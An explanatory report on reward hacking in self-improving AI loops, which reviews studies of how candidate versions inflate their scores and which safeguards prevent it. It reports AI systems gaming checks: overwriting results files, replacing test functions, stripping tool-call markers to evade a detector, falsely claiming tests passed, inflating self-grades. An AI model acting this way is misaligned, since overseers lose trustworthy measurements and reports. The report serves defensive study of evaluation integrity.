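# Preventing reward hacking in systems that evaluate their own improvements

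## How a self-improvement loop works and how its score can mislead

A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores the changed versions and keeps some of them. The changes can be to the system's prompt (its written instructions), code or tools, or to the training of the model inside it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such systems. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal scores the changes and people audit the outcomes. They also point out that "better" in this field always means better according to some evaluator. How useful a loop is therefore depends largely on how accurate its score is, and the score can rise while the system stays the same or gets worse.

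### One round of the loop

A hypothetical coding agent consists of a language model, which does not change, and a harness, the code that controls the model's tools, memory, search and checks. Its developers want it to repair bugs in any program a customer brings. To measure progress, they have collected 100 bugs, each with a few tests that a repaired program should pass. The agent currently repairs 60 of the bugs.

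A round starts with the proposer (sometimes called the improver), which reads the logs of earlier attempts and writes an edit to the harness, such as an instruction to rerun the tests before handing in a repair. The edited agent is the candidate, and the version currently kept is the incumbent. The loop runs the candidate on all 100 tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. A grader can be a program, a model or a person; here it is a script that runs the tests and counts the passes. If the candidate repairs 64 bugs against the incumbent's 60, the loop replaces the incumbent with the candidate. This decision is called a promotion, and the next round edits the promoted version.

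Real loops work in much the same way but are slower and more expensive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that the company Weco AI built to improve a research agent, a program that writes and tunes code against a measurable target. The proposer rewrites the research agent's code. The loop runs each rewritten version on a fixed set of tasks with the same dollar budget, so that a version can't score higher just by using more computation. A version becomes the incumbent only if its average grade beats the best grade so far. In eight days, the loop promoted seven of the proposer's 99 proposals, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs promoted two and four versions. The proposer in AIDE² was a separate, human-built agent that stayed fixed during the run. In some other loops, the incumbent edits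 itself, so a promotion also changes the proposer.

The candidate's 64 is a development score, the score the loop uses to choose among candidates. The makers care about true performance, which is the expected score on the whole range of tasks the system is meant for, under a correct grader. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for this. Let W be a task drawn at random from that whole range, and let s(A, W) be the score between 0 and 1 that system A gets on it. True performance is then the average V(A) = E[s(A, W)], while the development score is the average of s over the 100 tasks in hand. Promoting candidate B over incumbent A is a false promotion when V(B) − V(A) is zero or less, whatever the development scores were. The notation assumes that the grader's marks are correct, which is not true in two of the failures below.

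Nobody can observe V directly, so the loop needs a stand-in. The AIDE² grade is a careful stand-in because it comes from data that the research agents never saw while working. It is still a development score, because the loop used it to choose among versions, and Srikanth and colleagues do not present its rise as evidence of improvement beyond the development tasks.

### From proof to test

Older designs used something other than a test score to decide which changes to keep. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, had made the same criticism in 1987.

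Schmidhuber's own answer, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), was a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial program has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for future success such as the expected sum of later rewards. It works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof until it proves that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that waiting would not give higher utility. Since utility counts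 everything that happens afterwards, the proof covers all the later self-modifications that the rewrite leads to.

The guarantee is relative to the axioms and the utility function, so a machine with a badly chosen utility function would accept bad rewrites that it had proved useful. It must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Nobody has such axioms for a language model that repairs other people's code, and current systems have dropped the proof. In a 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the usual coding loop, in which the agent edits its own code, runs the test suite, keeps the version that passes more tests, and repeats. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. These systems rely on tests instead of a proof, and results on 100 bug repairs are much weaker evidence of future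 performance than a theorem.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceptance rule as sound if everything it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. The Gödel machine's rule is sound but misses infinitely many improvements. The paper proves that no program that always finishes can be both sound and complete for arbitrary candidates. The proof constructs a candidate that runs a copy of the acceptance rule on its own code. The candidate then works badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either verdict is wrong. The mathematics is classical, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and practical loops avoid this trap by limiting how long each candidate may run and how many candidates there are. Under such limits a rule can be both sound and complete, but only with respect to the time-limited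 score. This is the development score, and the result establishes no link between it and true performance.

### Three ways to a higher score

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. The false gain can be large. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search that reached a perfect score on 30 security tasks, with every program working and every exploit blocked, where the original harness had scored 46.7. False gains can have quite different causes, which need different remedies.

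Tampering is reward hacking that changes how scores are computed, recorded or used. Suppose a candidate version of the hypothetical coding agent contains forty edited lines, one of which writes "100" to the results file regardless of the test results. The agent still repairs 60 bugs, but the loop promotes it with a perfect score. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give a similar example, in which two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite the accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They look for tampering wherever the harness runs a version, measures it, selects it, records its result or passes it on to later rounds. Their definition rightly does not mention intent, because an edit made for a good reason can also inflate the score. For example, an edit might skip crashed tasks so that one crash cannot halt the whole run. If ten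 of the agent's 40 failures are crashes, its pass rate rises from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent, even though it repairs no more bugs.

A candidate can also leave the scoring alone and exploit a gap in the tests. Say that for twelve of the 100 bugs, the tests try only the inputs printed in the bug report. The incumbent repairs four of those twelve properly. A candidate adds an instruction to make sure the program returns the expected output for the printed inputs. It passes the tests for all twelve by writing small lookup tables, and the score rises from 60 to 68. The number of programs that work falls to 56, because lookup tables have replaced four proper repairs. Gaps like this are hard to foresee. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, quotes a user whose run produced a new type of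 list with its own meaning of "length". A scorer that relies on the length of such a list receives whatever number the program returns.

The proposer can exploit the gap without looking for it. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that can be illustrated with the 100 tasks. Suppose the tests stop after one minute, and the starting agent repairs all 100 bugs but takes longer than a minute on each, so it scores 0. Each edit then makes one repair fast enough to count and breaks another that was slow but correct. The score rises by one point a round while the number of correct repairs falls by one, until both reach 50 after 50 rounds. Every promotion followed the rule, but each promoted version was worse than the one before it, assuming that customers would rather wait than receive a broken program. Rerunning the versions with a longer time limit reveals the loss, and Moser and colleagues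 recommend doing this from time to time.

Luck can also raise the score. Language models do not give the same answer every time, so an agent that repairs 60 of 100 bugs on average will sometimes repair 55 and sometimes 66. Suppose the proposer offers ten candidates that each reword a sentence in the prompt to no effect. If each bug has a separate 60 per cent chance of being repaired, a useless candidate will repair 66 or more in roughly one run in eight, and the loop keeps the highest scorer of the ten. Luck also enters through the choice of tasks. A change may help on these 100 bugs but do nothing, or do harm, on the bugs that customers bring, and rerunning the same 100 will not reveal this. The danger grows with adaptive reuse, which means testing new candidates on the same tasks whose earlier results shaped them, because each round gives the proposer a little more information about these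 particular bugs. Sun and colleagues treat selection within a round, repeated testing over many rounds and adaptive reuse as separate sources of false promotion, and none of the three requires a fault in the grader.

Two thought experiments show that lucky selection doesn't require a flawed grader, and that tampering and gap exploitation don't require luck. If the loop had a perfect grader, one that tested every repair on every possible input and that no edit could reach, tampering and the lookup tables would stop working. The lucky score of 66 would remain, because all 66 repairs were correct. If the loop instead kept the faulty grader but had a million tasks of the same kind, each run a thousand times, luck would have almost no effect on the score. The tampered file would still read 100, and the lookup tables would still pass wherever the tests had the same gap.

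Some cases are harder to classify. *Harmony Harness* found that some versions produced in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine had the pattern of the search tasks written into their code. One assumed that every task was the same type of memory error, reached through the same branch of the program. A grader could correctly accept such a version's repair. The weakness was in the set of tasks, which was too uniform to expose the assumption. Testing the version on other tasks can reveal this problem, just as it can reveal a lucky score.

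### What later versions inherit

Ordinary reward hacking affects only a single attempt. If the agent cheats on bug 17, its makers get a worthless repair for that bug. But Wang and colleagues stress that in a self-improvement loop, the promoted change stays in the harness and later versions inherit it.

Once the loop has promoted the lookup-table instruction, every later candidate starts with it. The proposer sees in the logs that the twelve tasks are solved and turns to other tasks. The score to beat is now 68, so a candidate that drops the instruction and properly repairs 62 bugs loses, although it is better than any earlier version. An incumbent that scored 66 by luck can block that candidate in the same way if the loop never rescores it. For loops that keep many versions and breed from the best, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that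 a single hacked solution with an inflated score could dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population.

Some experimental evidence suggests that inherited faults outlast their cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted tasks with self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check on a website's identity. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip that check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Clean tests in later rounds therefore don't guarantee that an old fault is gone, presumably because testing removes only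 the faults that the tests penalise.

Hacking does not always increase when agents inherit earlier work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied chains of coding agents in which each agent used passing solutions from the previous one as references, and only the first link involved an agent that hacked. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks along the chain. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, hacking persisted in several chains after its source had left. These agents passed on solutions and did not edit a harness, so they are only loosely comparable to a self-improvement loop. In AIDE², a closer comparison, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often successive versions of their research agent hacked on a family of tasks outside the selection set. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the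 run, compared with 39 per cent for a human-engineered agent. This result comes from one lineage and covers the agents' conduct on their own tasks, so it does not show whether the loop's seven promotions were real improvements.

Since a false promotion can last, most safeguards try to prevent it or find it soon afterwards. An audit checks a claimed improvement independently of the loop's choices. A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in proposing or choosing changes, so it stops being held out once the loop starts choosing by its results. A fresh test set is stricter, using only tasks that are drawn or written after the candidate is fixed and that neither the loop nor its models have seen. New tasks alone will not expose the lookup tables if their tests also try only the printed inputs, so the grader needs attention too.

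| Failure | In the invented example | Safeguards meant for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The results file reads 100 whatever the tests returned | Scoring code that candidates cannot change; audits of edits and records |
| Exploiting a gap in the tests | Lookup tables pass twelve tasks | Graders independent of the loop; audits; held-out tests with different checks |
| Keeping lucky results | A useless edit scores 66 | Held-out tests; limited feedback to the proposer; statistical acceptance rules; fresh test sets |

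## When the system writes or judges its own tests

The lookup tables in the earlier example passed because the people who wrote the tests had left a gap. For many jobs nobody has written tests, so the system writes them, grades the answers itself, or both. Its checks then tend to have gaps where the system is already wrong. Suppose a customer reports that a program sorts dates badly, and the coding agent reads 03/04 as 3 April when the customer means 4 March. The agent changes the program to sort day-first dates and writes a test that expects the same format. The test passes, and more tests from the same agent would probably pass too.

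### Tests the system writes for itself

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on such tests can differ from a program's actual performance. The researchers had language models write programs that play Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests, and the model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The model saw the results of its own tests as a score from 0 to 1. The researchers separately ran the final program on 30 complete games that the model never saw. They also changed the conditions slightly, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the player's previous move.

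Seven models and five games gave 35 cases with valid self-test results. All 35 ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs scored below their game's random-play reference. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored 0 and random play scored 68.4. Six of the 15 cases come from Pong, where the worst possible result is −21 and random play gets −20.7. Those six programs lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play, but their self-scores were between 0.83 and 1.00.

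Guo and colleagues distinguish a failure to discover from a failure to retain. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a program that plays well, but its programs already pass nearly all of its own tests, so it sees no reason in the score to keep looking. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good program and later edits it away, while its tests change to match the new program's mistaken assumptions. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 with a new program and ended at 12.2, while the self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout.

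Stricter rules for the tests did not help much. On Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried one rule that allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, and another that required each program to beat a trivial baseline. Under either rule, four of the six models ended with a lower average than with no rule. Under the first rule, a model can still tighten a test that measures the wrong thing, and under the second, a program can beat the baseline while being worse than the incumbent.

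The paper's own method, SEAL, plays the candidate and the incumbent on hidden games and keeps the incumbent if the candidate is clearly worse. All six models did better with SEAL than without protection, but the number of proposals varied between those runs. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests, but restored the incumbent after each rejection, reached 13.9. Most of the gain in this comparison therefore came from restoring earlier versions, and the hidden games added only 1.5 points. This is weak support for self-written tests, because in the larger set of runs the same gate left three of five models below their unprotected average. With three runs per model, all these averages are noisy.

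*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) covers more practical work. A model interviews a simulated business user and builds an agent for a job such as checking invoices or rebooking flights. The model can also write an internal benchmark and use it to improve the agent. The experimenters then test the finished agent on held-out cases with new data.

For Claude Opus 4.8, they followed 24 improvement steps in 13 builds and scored each version on the model's own tests and on held-out cases. The average build gained 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on the held-out cases, though the two gains are not strictly on one scale because the model decides how hard its own tests are. On six of the 24 steps, the self-grade rose while the held-out score did not move, including a rise of 54.9 points in the single invoice-checking step. When both scores moved, they went in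 the same direction ten times out of eleven. In these builds, the self-written tests were therefore a fair guide to the direction of change but not to its size.

The 13 builds exclude eight others whose first self-grade was so high that it left nothing to improve. High self-grades were common across models. Of 132 builds, 86 reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, on average between the second and third evaluation, and 26 scored at least 0.99 on the first. Srivastava and colleagues think part of the reason may be that the median internal benchmark had only 7.5 test cases.

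The effect of optimising against such tests seems to depend on the harness. The benchmark's main score uses the worst result from three independent builds on each case. In the experimenters' harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7 per cent without the optimisation stage and 44.7 per cent with it. In Claude Code, a commercial harness, the score was 51.7 per cent without instructions to optimise and 59.1 per cent with them.

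### Grades the system gives itself

Some loops have no tests, and the agent just reports whether its last change helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how reliable these reports are. Their agent edited a small website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator the agent could not access calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The result depended on features such as page size, the number of steps and whether the page had a clear button.

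Park and Choi ran three versions of the loop. In one, the agent decided whether to keep an edit; in another, a stronger model decided; and in the third, the simulator did. Each version ran three times for six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56 per cent of them.

The report never varied, so it carried no information, and the loop that relied on it kept every edit. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then fell to 91 over the next three as the agent added a testimonial and other conventional touches. On average, this version of the loop finished 19 per cent below its best result.

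The stronger model read the full files, the latest edit and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to demand evidence and reject by default. It still accepted 40 per cent of the useless or harmful edits and rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. The two error rates add up to about 0.78, compared with 1 for a coin toss. The same judge made no errors on a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps, which it could check by reading the files. Even on that task, the agent's own reports were no use, and half of the edits accepted on the basis of those reports improved nothing.

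Guo and colleagues give a general limit that helps explain the difference. It applies to any gate that decides only from evidence visible to the agent. Let α be the rate at which the gate rejects sound changes and β the rate at which it accepts harmful ones. The gate then accepts sound changes at a rate of 1 − α, so the gap between its two acceptance rates is 1 − α − β. Because acceptance depends only on the visible evidence, this gap can't exceed TV, the largest difference in probability between sound and harmful changes for any event the gate could observe. Hence α + β ≥ 1 − TV. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, however good the judge is. If the files themselves show whether a change is sound, TV can be 1, which lowers the bound to 0.

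Some of the judge's errors may reveal little about real websites, because real users may not behave like simulated ones. The simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification, but the judge rejected that edit because it would only add unverified sign-ups, and many businesses would agree. Park and Choi describe their work as a pilot with one agent model, and they had not fixed their hypotheses in advance.

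That experiment did not train the agent to flatter itself, but Africa and Ting (2026) added such training in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means controlling the measurement of a reward instead of doing the rewarded task. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. Over 500 rounds, training made well-rewarded answers more likely. In the control condition, an external check set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the external check still set the reward, but the model also graded its own answer. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

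The last condition favours inflated grades because a model that always gives itself 1 receives the highest possible reward in every round. If honest work receives at most r on average, with r below 1, then each honest round yields at least 1 − r less reward on average. Later rounds can't make up the loss, because the inflated grade receives the maximum in those rounds too.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward approached 1.0, while its accuracy, which Africa and Ting measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and still by about 0.55 when they did not. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grades that did not affect the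 reward were about right or slightly too low. The experiment covers only small models and a very simple form of manipulation, so larger models could do better or worse.

### Why new tasks do not remove a shared error

Testing the final version on tasks that the loop has never used deals with lucky gains, but the new tasks also need a grader. If that grader makes the same mistakes as the first one, the false gain will still appear in the final results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of how studies evaluate self-improving systems, states this as a proposition that takes only a few lines to derive.

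As before, let V(s) be the true performance of version s. The development score is V(s) + b(s) plus noise, where b(s) is the grader's systematic bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The final audit gives V(s) + λb(s) plus noise. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how much of the bias the final grader shares. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way, and 0 for a grader whose errors have nothing to do with b. Assume that the remaining noise in the audit averages zero for every version the loop could select. Subtracting the starting version's audit score from the final version's then gives

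expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × (expected rise in b).

The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. More tasks reduce the noise, and unused tasks make it more plausible that the noise averages to zero, but neither changes the last term.

Suppose a language model grades the coding agent's repairs by reading them instead of running them, and tends to give higher scores to repairs with confident explanations. The starting agent repairs 60 per cent of bugs and gets 5 extra points for its explanations. By the end of the loop, the agent repairs 62 per cent and gets 20 extra points. An auditor then grades both versions on 1,000 new bugs.

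| Grader | Starting agent | Final agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grader (true performance) | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Development judge, or an auditor with λ = 1 | 65 | 82 | 17 |
| Auditor with λ = 0.6 | 63 | 74 | 11 |
| Auditor with λ = 0 | 60 | 62 | 2 |

The auditor with λ = 0.6 reports a gain of 11 points on previously unused bugs, but 9 of those points are false. The bias grows because the loop selects on the sum of V and b, so a candidate can win promotion with a better explanation as easily as with a better repair. If λ is not negative and each promotion raises b by at least δ, the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ times the expected number of promotions. Here, five promotions each add 3 points of bias, which produces 0.6 × 15 = 9 false points.

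Chen and colleagues describe a robotics experiment by Jiaming Wang that shows how reward hacking can happen when the grader is an ordinary program. The improvement loop accepted a new skill only after trials that included fresh scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the agent never completed the target task. The grader counted the robot as having reached its target if it was anywhere within a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

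A judge from another company does not guarantee a small λ either. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou, which Chen and colleagues also describe, a model's own judge passed 72 per cent of the model's answers at first and 94 per cent later, while accuracy on a hidden exact-match test stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

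The held-out gain of 3.2 points in *AppSci-Bench* deserves the same suspicion, because language models did part of the held-out grading. But the gap between the two gains does not depend on grading by language models. On the airline task, where programs did all the held-out grading, the average build gained 37.4 points on its own tests and 6.0 on the held-out ones.

### When the grader changes between rounds

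Some loops edit the grader as well as the system. Chen and colleagues found 14 such loops among the 90 studies in their main group, and eight of those reported no fixed external reference for the changes. When the grader changes, scores from different rounds are on different scales, and they can rise even if the system hasn't improved.

Suppose the coding agent's score rises from 60 to 75 after the loop edits both the agent and the grader. When the developers swap the graders, the old agent scores 73 with the new grader and the new agent scores 61 with the old one. Almost all of the rise therefore came from the change of grader. This cross-check takes only two extra grading runs, but it doesn't show which grader is right. The new grader may have dropped a faulty test that rejected good repairs, or a sound test that rejected bad ones.

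The Atari programs had the same problem. The models could rewrite their tests in every round, so a self-score of 1.00 in the tenth round was not comparable to a 1.00 in the first. This makes the loss of an earlier gain hard to detect from inside the loop, since the test that would have exposed it may no longer exist.

One safeguard is to replace a loop's grader only when the new one does well against a fixed external reference. Iacob and colleagues built this rule into the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their graders evolve together. Chen and colleagues accept that the rule makes successive graders comparable, but point out that it does not validate the scores those graders give. The system's evolved prover appeared to outscore a human-engineered one on mathematical proofs, but the scoring panel included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader's marks, the evolved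 prover scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one 4.08.

### What to check a grader against

Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. In the table above, such a reference would give the two versions 60 and 62. From the first version to the second, the judge's excess over the reference grows from 5 to 20 points and the auditor's grows from 3 to 12, so λ = 9/15 = 0.6. Real scores are noisy, so the estimate would need many answers. For the reference, Chen and colleagues suggest an executable check, a fixed labelled set or an expert panel with measured agreement.

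An executable check runs the program or inspects the result, so confident prose does not affect it. In one case from the census, the system MASS improved according to model judges while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. But an executable check is a reference only for the property it tests. The robot's distance check and the tests that the Atari models wrote were both executable. A check's independence depends on who wrote it and what they knew. The candidate must also be unable to tamper with the check, which is a separate problem.

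Developers can test a model judge on a fixed labelled set, which is a collection of answers whose correct verdicts are already known. MedRSI, a medical system in the census, tests its judge on cases that experts have settled and then freezes the judge. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's agreement with the reference on answers produced after optimisation. A judge may do well on the starting agent's plain answers but badly on the persuasive ones that the loop later finds. A set from before the run contains none of those persuasive answers, so someone has to label new answers from time to time.

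Open-ended work, such as reports or medical advice, may have nothing to execute, so people have to judge it. To measure their agreement, at least two experts grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Human checking of the census showed that an assistant based on a language model had been too generous in judging whether papers kept their evaluation separate from selection. The assistant first coded how each paper had evaluated its system, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.91 for some items, such as the subject area, and lower for others. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174.

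Experts on a panel can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share a mistaken habit. Chen and colleagues warn that human raters may also share errors with the development score. None of the four experiments above used an expert panel, so they can't be used to estimate how many false promotions one would prevent.

### Can a generated grader be good enough?

In the Atari study, the model that wrote the program also wrote its tests. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that a better-designed process can generate reliable graders, which they call verifiers. Most tasks from real use come without a grader, and graders written by people are expensive and often faulty. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, they flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks kept as SWE-bench Verified,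 26 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

Veritas is a harness in which a coding agent reads a task and writes a program that will later mark attempts as pass or fail. For tasks that involve running something, the agent sees no reference solution, official test or attempt while it writes. The harness gives the agent a list of the evidence the grader will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, and nine short principles for writing checks. One instruction deals with empty claims. If a customer-service agent writes that it has cancelled a booking, the grader must check the database, and the message can't override the record there.

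Zhang and colleagues compared the generated graders with the official ones, after removing tasks on which the official grader failed their own checks. They measured agreement with kappa, counting a missing verdict as an error. Veritas scored 0.787 on τ²-bench, which covers airline and banking service, 0.720 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.465 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 0.548 on the related science benchmark TB-Science. On each benchmark, it scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same underlying model. Removing the nine principles cut its τ²-bench score to 0.250.

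Kappa is easier to interpret when converted to an error rate. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. If both graders pass half of all attempts, c is 0.5. A kappa of 0.787 then means that about 11 per cent of verdicts are wrong or missing, and 0.465 means about 27 per cent. The two lower results come from the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues added after fixing the design, so they are the fairer test. Those benchmarks also have heavier environments, and most of the ordinary agents did badly on them too. The advantage did not hold for every model. With GPT-5.6-sol, the vendor's harness, Codex CLI, did better on all three execution-scored benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

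The generated graders were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. Excessive strictness is safer for a loop than excessive leniency, because wrongly rejecting an improvement wastes time, while a wrongly accepted change stays in the system. But a grader that rejects more than half of the correct solutions could stall the loop, or reward candidates for matching the particular form it accepts.

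It is also easier for a grader to agree with official verdicts on a fixed set of attempts than to stay accurate under selection by a loop. The experimenters made most of the attempts themselves, for example by deleting a line or corrupting a file in the reference solution. A loop keeps producing attempts and retains those that pass, so it tends to find whatever errors the grader has. Two graders with the same kappa can fare very differently in a loop if one errs at random and the other always accepts the same type of bad repair. The second pattern seems more likely when one model writes both the grader and the candidates, because a misreading of the task, like the misreading of the dates, would affect both. Kappa against official verdicts does not measure this overlap in errors, which λ describes.

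Zhang and colleagues have not yet run the generated graders inside a self-improvement loop, which they list as future work. They did use a loop to improve Veritas, the system that writes the graders, but that loop relied on outside graders. It kept an edit only if the edit raised agreement with those graders' official verdicts on a set of validation tasks, which happened in four of 32 rounds.

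## Keeping the scoring code out of reach and auditing changes

A correct grader is little use if a candidate can change what the grader reads or how its result is handled. In a loop that edits a harness, this can happen by accident, because the harness often runs the tests, writes the logs and saves the results. Developers can move the scoring code out of the candidate's reach and check each edit for tampering.

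### A detector that relied on editable code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The starting agent was a fixed language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The loop keeps an archive of versions rather than a single incumbent, and each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The harm from a false gain is therefore that a version gets more offspring than it deserves.

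In 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents worked under time limits in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can affect. They could not edit the code that chose parents and maintained the archive.

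Zhang and colleagues also tried the loop on a different problem, false claims of tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not called any tool.

To catch false claims of tool use, the harness put special markers in its record whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could score one point for making no false claims and, if it made none, up to one more for using tools throughout. The highest possible average was 2.0.

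In 150 rounds, the best honest version scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the marked entries in the record with a new format that had no markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector relied on the markers and could no longer catch them.

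During self-modification, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent. They report that this kind of hacking happened more often when the agent could see them, but they give no rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hiding the functions did not stop version 114 from hacking, because the detector depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. A record of tool calls kept by the sandbox would have survived the edit. A reviewer could also have easily missed the edit, because its comment described a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine cleanup to anyone who doesn't know what the markers are for.

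### Five barriers

Developers usually combine several barriers, because each one blocks a different route to the score.

**A separate process.** In *Steering RL Training*, a study of a small model learning to solve programming problems, the tests and the model's code ran in the same process (a running program with its own memory). The test script defined a function called run_tests() and then ran the model's code, which could replace that function by defining another with the same name. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It found the loophole in every unprotected run, after about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models exploited it in 79 per cent of their answers. Some replacement functions returned without testing anything, and others printed the test cases instead of checking them.

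If the tests run in a separate process, replacing run_tests() in the candidate's process does not affect them. The two processes still have to exchange answers, and plain numbers and text are safer to pass than objects with their own behaviour, such as the list with its own definition of "length" in the AlphaEvolve run.

**Read-only files.** The operating system can block writes to the test scripts and the results file. This would stop the candidate that writes "100" to the results file, unless it can change the permissions. A candidate could still read the expected answers or change the command that starts the test script. Comparing each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with a stored copy reveals edits but does not prevent them.

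**Hidden checks.** A proposer has more difficulty optimizing for a check it cannot see. Developers can hide a check's code, test cases or results. AIDE² graded its research agents on data they never saw. Version 114 suggests that even a hidden check needs evidence from a source the candidate cannot edit.

**Fresh workspaces.** Each attempt can start in a new copy of the task's files, so that a cached answer or altered test from an earlier attempt cannot affect it. But the new copy can still contain the answer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large language models, lists several leftovers that can reveal a correct repair, including build logs, compiled files and later entries in a project's version history. Models also fetched answers from the internet. In one task, a model that had to repair the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the repair there.

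Xiaomi deleted the leftovers, restricted network access, and then had a "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. The agent found many, so Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and the search until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment. This is good evidence that the environments no longer contained exploits this agent could find. The boundary may also have to withstand a deliberate attack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions a case in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark.

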